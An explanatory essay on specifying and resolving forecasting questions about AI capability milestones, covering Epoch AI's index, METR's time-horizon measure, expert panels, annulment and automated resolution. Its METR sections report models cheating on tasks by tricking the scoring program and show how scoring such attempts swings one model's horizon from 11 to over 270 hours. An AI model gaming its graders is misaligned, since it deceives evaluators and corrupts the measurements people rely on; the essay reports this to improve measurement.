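The meaning of "Will any model reach 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by September 2027?" depends on Epoch AI keeping its current anchors. If Epoch AI moved GPT-5 from 150 to 100, a score of 180 would be far harder to reach.

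An author can use named models instead of a number:

"Will any AI model released by 30 September 2027 lead GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by at least 1.5 times as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet?"

On the present scale GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the new model has to be 30 points above GPT-5, at 180. If the best models gained 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, one would reach 180 in September 2027. The question would keep its meaning if Epoch AI changed its anchors, because adding a constant to every value changes neither gap, and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. "At least 30 points above GPT-5" would keep its meaning after the first change but not the second.

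All the values have to come from the same edition. In autumn 2025 GPT-5 was about 5.8 points above o3, but in the September 2026 edition the gap was 2.9. Suppose a question asked when a model would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above o3. If all the values come from the September 2026 edition, the threshold is about 152.9, which Gemini 3 Pro passed on its release in November 2025. A resolver who applied the old gap of 5.8 to the new edition would set the threshold at 155.8, which no model passed until GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026.

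The resolution criteria for the example could read:

- The resolver uses the first full table of the general index that Epoch AI publishes on or after 1 January 2028, and saves a copy.
- All three models' values come from that table. The resolver uses the main published values and ignores the intervals.
- If Epoch AI lists several settings of a model, the highest value counts.
- If the table omits GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the resolver adds its archived scores and recalculates the index with Epoch AI's public code.

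A simpler question, such as whether any DeepSeek model will rank above Claude Fable 5 in the first edition of 2028, is only about order and needs no scale. The question writer should avoid pairs of models that are likely to finish close together, because a recalculation can reverse their order, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini.

The alternative is to freeze an edition. The question writer saves its difficulties and slopes on the day the question opens, and the resolver later uses them to calculate the capability of new models, much as Epoch AI does for its mathematics index. Later changes in the choice of benchmarks then have no effect, but the saved benchmarks will become saturated. By the published values, a model at 180 should score 99.9% on ARC-AGI and 94% on WeirdML, both outside the 10% to 90% range that Epoch AI requires. A frozen edition is better for a question that runs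 for about a year and whose hardest benchmarks still have low scores. For longer questions, comparing named models in a later edition is more likely to give an answer, even though Epoch AI will have chosen some of the benchmarks after the forecasts were made.

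## Stating the milestone in human working time

A threshold such as "50% on SWE-bench Pro" is defined only for a particular set of tasks, but a threshold in hours of human work can still be used after those tasks are replaced. If a question asks when AI systems will complete programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, testers can write new eight-hour jobs after the old ones leak or become too easy. METR's time horizon uses this unit. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate (usually 50% or 80%).

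Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark suited both GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person a second to research problems designed for a full working day. People had worked on both the short and long tasks, so METR could put them on one scale without the chain of overlapping AI scores that Epoch AI's index needs.

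### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
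2. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the text it may produce. Reviewers then look for attempts in which it cheated, for example by tricking the scoring program.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures: success probability = σ(slope × (ln h − ln t)). Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

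The formula matches the one behind Epoch AI's index, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of a benchmark's estimated difficulty. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/slope</sup>.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1. Its predicted success rate is 33% on eight-hour tasks and 80% on one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If the slope were 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

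A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chances vary from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes by METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

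### The change of tasks in January 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

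It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. The 14 are bridge models in all but name, and their horizons moved by very different amounts:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
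| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but a forecasting question usually depends on the central estimate. For example, a question about whether any model released by the end of August 2025 would have a horizon of at least three hours has different answers on the two suites. GPT-5 had the longest horizon on the old suite, at 2 hours 18 minutes, so the answer was "No". Its horizon on the new suite is 3 hours 34 minutes, which changes the answer to "Yes".

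METR also ran five models on the old tasks with the new software, which helps to separate the effects of the two changes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the new software, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. The software therefore seems to have lowered it by 7% and the tasks to have raised it by 19%, although some of both differences is random variation between runs. METR attributes most of the changes across models to the new tasks and this random variation. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 when only the software changed.

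#### Why the trend became steeper

The trend line became steeper because the weaker models' horizons fell and the stronger ones' rose. The estimated doubling time dropped from about 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant news in the update. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

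The difference between doubling times of 165 and 131 days matters for long forecasts. Over two years, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 107 hours at the slower rate and about 238 hours at the faster one.

The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR reused the old values for the earliest models in the trend, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

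METR's measurement changed with the update because it used a different sample of tasks, revised times for some of them, and new software, but the unit was still an hour of human work. A question stated in hours therefore keeps its meaning when METR replaces its tasks, though its answer may still depend on which tasks METR uses.

### When the same attempts give a different horizon

A model's horizon can also change even if nobody changes the tasks or reruns the model. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalized steep curves too strongly. Such penalties are commonly used to keep a statistical fit from following the data too closely, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the strongest models' 50% horizons. When METR corrected the mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. A cut of just over 6% would take a model from 320 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5's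 January value, to below five hours.

METR then examined how much other defensible choices would matter, using Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours:

- The model occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR pretended that it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record was now better. With no failures on easy tasks to explain, the program fitted a steeper curve, which crossed 50% sooner.
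- Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- Leaving out the public tasks cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the improvement over Claude Opus 4.5 on those tasks came from a handful of optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

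METR found that its results generally stayed within the published confidence intervals under reasonable changes to the analysis. But those intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate, so a question with a threshold inside them could still resolve either way.

The scoring of cheating can matter far more. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts where the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. The effect is so large because METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond them, and reclassifying a few attempts can move that point by days of working time. A question with a 40-hour threshold would have resolved "No" on the lowest estimate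 and "Yes" on the other two.

### A forecast that reached the end of the scale

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

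The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that included her 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile. The measurement was therefore too imprecise to show which part of her forecast was right. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. Lee adds that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

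A milestone can be set at any number of hours of human working time, but a suite of tasks can measure only up to some maximum. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Cotra's median was already above that limit.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. This should help with the ceiling, but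 anyone resolving a question from early 2026 that refers only to "METR's time horizon" now has to decide whether the new tasks count.

### What a question in hours has to specify

Take the question "Will any AI model released by 31 December 2027 have a time horizon of at least 100 hours?" Its author should settle these points:

- **The suite.** The author can name a release, such as Time Horizon 1.1, or accept whichever one METR uses on the resolution date. A threshold of 100 hours rules out Time Horizon 1.1, which can't measure horizons that long.
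- **The success rate.** Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour.
- **The date of the estimate.** Later corrections may change a published value, so the resolver should know whether to use the first value or the one on METR's page on a particular day.
- **Cheating.** For a question about ability, the best default is to count a cheating attempt as a failure. This may underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly, but it doesn't reward cheating.
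- **Uncertainty.** The author can use the central estimate or require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed the threshold. If METR labels a value unreliable or gives only a lower bound, the rules should say whether it counts.
- **Missing models.** METR doesn't test every important release. The August 2026 copy of its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. The rules should say who tests a leading model that METR skips.

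A question about the speed of progress also needs a starting date and a rule for choosing models. METR's January update contains doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, all for the new suite and the same success rate but with different starting dates.

Comparing a new model with a named older one works fairly well for Epoch AI's index, but it gives less protection against benchmark changes for milestones stated in human working time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2.5 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on METR's old task suite and 3.6 times as long on the new one.

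### Estimating horizons on other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a way to convert scores on an existing benchmark into human working time without running any models. The method requires published AI scores and some estimate of how long each task takes a person.

If results are available for individual tasks, or at least for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fits a horizon and a slope for each model. It also allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If more than half of the models have very shallow slopes, METR leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis, because the time a task takes humans then predicts too poorly how hard it is for AI.

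Often only a model's total score is public, and one number can't determine both the horizon and the slope. In those cases, METR assumes the average slope from its own suite, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then searches for the horizon that would produce the model's score, given the task lengths.

Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes and a model scores 90%. Under METR's assumed slope, its horizon is about 6.3 hours. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon is only 1.8 hours. At a score of 50%, the horizon would be 30 minutes whatever the slope. The method is therefore most reliable for models with middling scores and works worst near saturation, when a forecaster is most likely to need a replacement.

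METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks for which it also had detailed results. On its own suite, the two methods usually agreed to within 25%, and always to within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper, the shortcut overstated how fast the horizon grew.

#### What METR found

METR applied these methods to nine benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's driving software. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models' horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tests of operating websites or a computer's graphical interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's software doubled more slowly, around every 20 months. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

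These results support the claim that METR's original trend wasn't specific to METR's tasks. They also show that AI has no single time horizon across all kinds of work. A question about when AI will do "a day's work" could resolve years apart for programming and for operating a computer by sight, so the question has to specify the kind of work.

In some areas the unit doesn't work at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A naive extrapolation puts its 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, but a longer video often doesn't make a question harder, because the answer may depend on only a few moments. METR also found no significant relationship between the price of a freelance programming job and o1's success on it. For benchmarks like these, METR suggests that the plain percentage score may be more informative.

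### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care METR took in building its tasks but considers the chart's premise flawed. He objects first to measuring difficulty by human time. A tedious job can take a person hours without being hard for a computer. METR's evidence for the unit comes from its own tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR called human experts' times "strongly predictive" of whether a model would succeed. METR also accepts that human time is a very imperfect proxy for what is difficult for AI, as GPT-5's mixed results on two-hour tasks suggest.

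Even if longer tasks are harder on average, equal multiples of time need not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI. The result was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was three or four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so part of the rapid growth between them may come from crossing this range. A forecaster who extrapolates from those years could expect later doublings too soon.

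#### The times themselves

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals, most from leading universities, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. If METR timed slower people instead, the human time for every task would be longer and every time horizon would be higher.

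The problem is worst for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and relied on estimates for the rest. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of about four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

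METR averages human times from successful attempts only. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons but doesn't change their growth rate. A question about growth is therefore safer against errors in human times than one about a fixed number of hours. Changing the tasks can still affect the growth rate, and it shortened METR's doubling time by about a fifth. Giving harder tasks to stronger people could also distort the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done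 this.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin cites METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work, including that they involve no other agents and that few penalize mistakes. METR replies that readers should take a two-hour task to mean two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, who lacks the background of someone already on the project. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

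For its November update, METR tested models on some work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from AI companies allow a more direct comparison. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. People who know a project well may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would explain only part of the gap. However, the benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolations, and he adjusted OpenAI's figures himself.

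Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. Whether this is true depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's formula holds and the middle of each range represents its tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of about five months, which is not far from METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

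Both results come from only two ranges of task length, and the 80% figures lie far outside those ranges. The results still suggest that a question about real research should state the range and the success rate directly, for example whether agents will complete 60% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by a given month. Only OpenAI can supply the answer, and according to Naam it had already updated its methodology between its September and November reports.

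## Resolving a question when the original benchmark is gone

Suppose that a question asked whether any model released by the end of 2027 would score 90% on a benchmark. By the deadline the benchmark's makers have replaced it with a harder version, and no recent model has a published score on the old one. The resolver can still try four things, in this order:

1. Run a saved copy of the old benchmark on the leading models that meet the deadline.
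2. If nobody can run it, convert those models' scores on the successor into scores on the old benchmark.
3. If the converted scores leave too much doubt, ask a panel of experts.
4. If the panel can't decide either, annul the question, which means closing it without scoring anyone's forecast.

The methods are in this order because each adds an error that the previous one didn't have. A direct run measures what the question is about. A conversion adds link error, a panel adds its members' opinions, and annulment gives no answer. The earlier methods also leave better evidence for checking the result.

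| Method | Main cost | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct run | Computing and testers' time (at most $2,000 per run for 400 tasks at $5 each) | The model's answers and the grader's output; anyone with a copy can repeat the run |
| Conversion | Little, if someone ran bridge models on both versions while the old one still worked | The bridge models' scores and the arithmetic |
| Expert panel | Several hours from each member | The votes, and the reasons if members write them down |
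| Annulment | Forecasters get no score for their work | The stated reason |

A question's organisers need somebody to pay for running the benchmark directly. According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, the platform rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. Setting up and running a benchmark takes far longer.

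Delays make it harder to test models directly, because developers withdraw old ones. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was due to resolve on 29 August 2025 and was still unresolved that October. If an eligible model is no longer available, a newer model's score can't justify a "Yes". But if the developer's newer, stronger model fails to reach 90%, "No" is fairly safe.

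### Why annulment comes last

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without an answer. It uses "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question was wrong. "Ambiguous" fits if nobody tested the leading models and nobody can do so now, while "Annulled" fits better if the makers withdrew the benchmark because its answer key was faulty. Metaculus introduced "Annulled" only in April 2023, so it wasn't available for the 2021 question on the Loebner Prize.

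Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows their wording whenever it can. If two forecasters can reasonably interpret the wording differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Resolving the question as "Ambiguous" gives neither a score, which is fairer but wastes their work. In February 2022, Metaculus resolved *How much will international AI and ML course enrollment grow* (2019) as "Ambiguous", more than two years after it had closed to forecasts, so none of its 42 forecasters received a score.

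The prospect of annulment can also distort forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some model will be able to score 90% on a benchmark by the deadline. If one can, the benchmark will probably be saturated and abandoned, so she puts the chance of annulment at 60%. If none can, she puts it at 20%. The question then has a 20% chance of resolving "Yes" and a 40% chance of resolving "No". Because annulled questions aren't scored, her best forecast is 33%, even though she puts the chance of a capable model at 50%.

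It is hard to say how often AI questions end without an answer. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. But some questions had horizons of more than six years, so many of the other 42 may not have been due yet.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 Lagerros and Goldhaber announced a standing panel that any forecasting project could use, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. They wanted it to answer four kinds of question:

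- Counterfactual questions, such as the one about Othello.
- Similarity questions, such as the one about two versions of Dota.
- Definition-of-terms questions ask what a phrase such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" covers.
- Valuation questions ask for a judgement where there is no agreed measurement, such as how plausible a research agenda will seem in three years.

Lagerros and Goldhaber planned to start with at least five members and perhaps expand to 20 or more. Members needed a technical background in AI, at least as doctoral students, and some understanding of forecasting. They would come from a range of organisations and research fields, meet about once a quarter, and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Lagerros and Goldhaber expected each batch of questions to take a member three hours, plus two to six hours of overhead, or 25 to 45 hours in total for five members.

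Other panels have needed more time. In 2016 the OECD brought together 11 computer scientists for two days to judge whether AI could answer the questions in a test of adults' skills. For a follow-up in 2021, 11 experts completed an online survey and then discussed the results for four hours.

To get a verdict, a project had to fill in the *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, a form from Parallel Forecast, which Lagerros and Goldhaber ran. The project had to give the exact wording that the Council would see and show forecasters the same wording. The form's example title was "Comparison of NLP [natural language processing] benchmarks", so comparing benchmarks was clearly an intended use. Parallel Forecast would choose among the requests if there were too many, and might prepare a briefing for the Council's members.

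This gave Parallel Forecast a lot of influence. If five members are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 94% of the time. But if all five rely on the same briefing and it is wrong, the extra members add almost nothing.

Lagerros and Goldhaber intended to add the verdicts to the AI Forecasting Dictionary as guidance for later cases. There is no sign that the Council ever published a verdict. The copyright notice on Parallel's dictionary is still dated 2019. QURI, a forecasting organisation with both men on its board, describes its budget for Parallel Forecast's projects as "currently inactive", on an undated page whose timeline ends in 2020. The Council's design is useful, but it doesn't show how well such a panel works in practice.

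### Do forecasters end up predicting the judges?

The main objection to a panel is that forecasters will study its members instead of AI. The problem is clearest when a question has a single judge. In a tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, who have outstanding records, put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The two groups may disagree about AI, about how demanding Bostrom's standard is, or about whether he will comment at all.

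Lagerros and Goldhaber were aware of this risk. For valuation questions, they wanted judges whose opinions would be harder to forecast than the thing being judged, so that forecasters would have little reason to study the judges.

Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, argues that letting a judge decide is a significant drawback only when the verdict is hard to predict. If the purpose of a question is clear and people trust the judge, forecasters can predict what the question was meant to ask. A judge can also follow a question's purpose when its literal wording misses it. Gil's example is a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the contract resolved "No". A benchmark question that accepts only a developer's published score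 can fail in the same way.

A comment under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* similarly complains that Metaculus sometimes resolves questions on a technicality, against the answer that seems clearly right. Most benchmark questions have a clear purpose, so a panel's decisions should usually be predictable. The objection matters more in close cases, where four safeguards can help.

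#### Named judges

If the author names the judges when the question opens, forecasters can read what the judges have written, and nobody can pick a friendly judge after a dispute begins. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. The two bettors had not defined "regularly" or "restaurant" and eventually needed an arbiter, who wasn't certain that the final answer was right.

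Metaculus now allows only its own administrators to resolve questions. This rule would not allow the arrangement in its 2020 question on weakly general AI, in which the author and two experts he chooses settle disagreements. An author could instead ask what a named outside panel will conclude and leave the administrators to record the result.

#### A stated standard of proof

Judges need to know how sure they have to be, and a majority vote can hide how sure they are. Suppose the standard is 95%. If three judges put the probability at 96% and two put it at 60%, the panel votes "Yes" by three to two, although the average probability is only 82%. If all five put it at 94%, they vote "No" unanimously. It would be better to have the judges submit probabilities and compare the average with the standard.

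#### Past verdicts

Forecasters can learn how a panel thinks from its earlier decisions, but only if the panel explains them. The Council's members would have promised to vote, but they would not have had to justify their votes. If they had answered only "Yes" when asked whether an agent for a new version of Dota matched OpenAI Five, later forecasters would not have known whether the members cared about compute, reaction time or the strength of the opponents.

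#### Random selection

Lagerros and Goldhaber suggested drawing the judges for each verdict at random from a larger group. This makes the judges harder to lobby, which matters when people have money at stake. Gil cites a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone paid him to delete tweets, and several traders made more than $10,000.

A random draw also adds luck. If 12 people in a pool of 20 would vote "Yes" and 8 would vote "No", a random panel of 5 has only a 70% chance of reaching the majority's answer. With a panel of 11, the chance is 84%. The best compromise is probably to name the whole pool when the question opens and, at the deadline, draw the largest panel the organisers can afford.

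### How two people scored the same milestones

Judges may also disagree about events that have already happened. AI Impacts's 2016 survey asked AI researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. In February 2023, a researcher decided which of the tasks AI could already do and counted ten, with a 90% interval of seven to 15. Someone else who had been scoring the same survey then compared notes and disagreed on five:

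| Task | Researcher's first verdict | Other scorer's verdict | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | Met | Not met | Met |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | Not met | Met | Not met, with some doubt |
| Beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Write a high-school essay that would get high marks | Not met | Met | Not met by the cut-off date |
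| Explain its own play in computer games | Not met | Met | Met |

The disagreements had several causes. On transcription, the other scorer had misremembered the criterion as matching the best professional transcribers. On StarCraft, the scorers disagreed about whether "the best" players meant professionals in general or the champions, whom DeepMind's AlphaStar had not beaten on equal terms. On translation, one had run a few quick tests of ChatGPT, while the other had asked three bilingual friends. On essays, both came to think that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was good enough, but it was released too late to count.

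A researcher at AI Impacts questioned another task, which was to write a sorting program in Python when "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models had already seen many sorting programs in training. The researcher who scored the survey took "given" to mean what the system receives after training, so they counted the task as met. The wording supports either reading.

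The researcher changed two of the 32 verdicts, on StarCraft and on explaining games. The total stayed at ten, but the survey respondents' accuracy looked slightly worse. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, rose from 0.19 to 0.21. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the two changes removed a third of the respondents' apparent advantage over that strategy.

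A larger problem affected tasks that the two people did not dispute. The survey was about what would be feasible if a leading lab tried, but the researcher counted a task only if someone had publicly done it. The respondents had given a 90% chance that superhuman play at Angry Birds would be feasible within six years. The researcher marked it "not met" but suggested that this was mainly because no lab had seriously tried. Lagerros and Goldhaber had found the same fault in the Angry Birds question, and here it arose during resolution. Instructions to a panel should therefore repeat that a lack of attempts is not evidence of failure.

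Most of the other disagreements disappeared once the two people compared sources and reread the criteria. A panel should do the same, but its members should first record their own verdicts, as the OECD's experts did in 2021. Others can then see how far the members agreed before the discussion.

### Automated resolution

AI agents can now do part of a resolver's work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them the following January. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 then examined the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

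A human expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and in the other two the system gave an answer when it should have annulled the question. The expert thought three of the 100 needed annulment.

| | Automated system (95% interval) | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need annulment | 3.9% (1.1–8.4%) | About 8% |
| Wrong resolutions | 4.9% (1.6–9.8%) | No comparable figure |

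The estimates are slightly higher than three and four in 100 because Bosse and colleagues first treated every possible rate as equally likely. They conclude that their questions are at least as good as those on Metaculus, but the interval for annulments includes 8%. Their questions also ran for less than three months, while a Metaculus question may run for years, which gives its sources much more time to disappear.

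The system was poor at recognising when a question had no answer. It annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, whereas a rate of 3.9% implies about 58. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept the text in search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. The system caught only one of the three questions that the expert annulled. All three had lost their data source or had never had a usable one, which is also the difficulty with a question whose benchmark has vanished.

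The study's 12 topic groups did not include AI benchmarks, but some of the agents' other weaknesses would also matter for benchmark questions. The agents struggled to establish that an obscure event had not happened, which a resolver has to do before answering that no model reached 90%. They also had trouble with pages that load data only after a click, as many leaderboards do.

The agents are still useful for collecting evidence. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary by the company that built the system, notes that Opus 4.5 used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to verify data. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance. For benchmark questions, it would be sensible for agents to find scores and archived tables, and for a person to check every "No" and every question whose source is missing.

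### A converted score just above the threshold

We can now apply the four steps to the earlier example with three bridge models. A score of 90% on the old benchmark converted to 79% on its successor, and a new model has scored 81% on the successor. Nobody can run the old benchmark anymore, and the question's rules require 95% confidence for a "Yes".

In log-odds, the new score is 1.45 and the converted threshold is 1.32. The standard error of the link was 0.052, so the gap of 0.13 is about 2.6 standard errors. With only three bridge models, that gives about 94% confidence, just below the standard, though it would give more than 99% with many. A score of 82% would have given 97% with the same three models.

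This calculation treats 81% as an exact measure of the model's ability. But the successor contains a limited number of tasks, and the model might have done slightly better or worse on another set of the same difficulty. The standard error from this source, in log-odds, is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)),

where n is the number of tasks and p is the score. For 400 tasks and a score of 81%, it is 0.127, more than twice the link error. The two errors are independent, so the combined standard error is √(0.127² + 0.052²), or about 0.138. The gap is now slightly less than one standard error.

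| Errors included | Confidence that the model passes |
|---|---|
| Link error only | 94% |
| Link error and sampling error, 1,000 tasks | 91% |
| Link error and sampling error, 400 tasks | 83% |
| Link error and sampling error, 100 tasks | 69% |

If the new model's shift between versions also varies as much as the three bridge models' did, the figure for 400 tasks falls to about 78%. The alternative threshold of 77% doesn't settle the question either, because its interval is too wide.

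The evidence favours "Yes" but falls well short of 95%. Resolving the question as "No" for that reason would be a mistake, because the same figures give "No" a probability of only about 20%. A better rule is to resolve "Yes" when the converted score gives at least 95% confidence in "Yes", resolve "No" when it gives at most 5%, and send everything in between to the panel. With 400 tasks, and counting only link error and sampling error, whole-number scores of 83% or more would resolve "Yes" and scores of 75% or less would resolve "No". The panel would decide scores from 76% to 82%, and could consider other evidence, such as the model's results on similar benchmarks.

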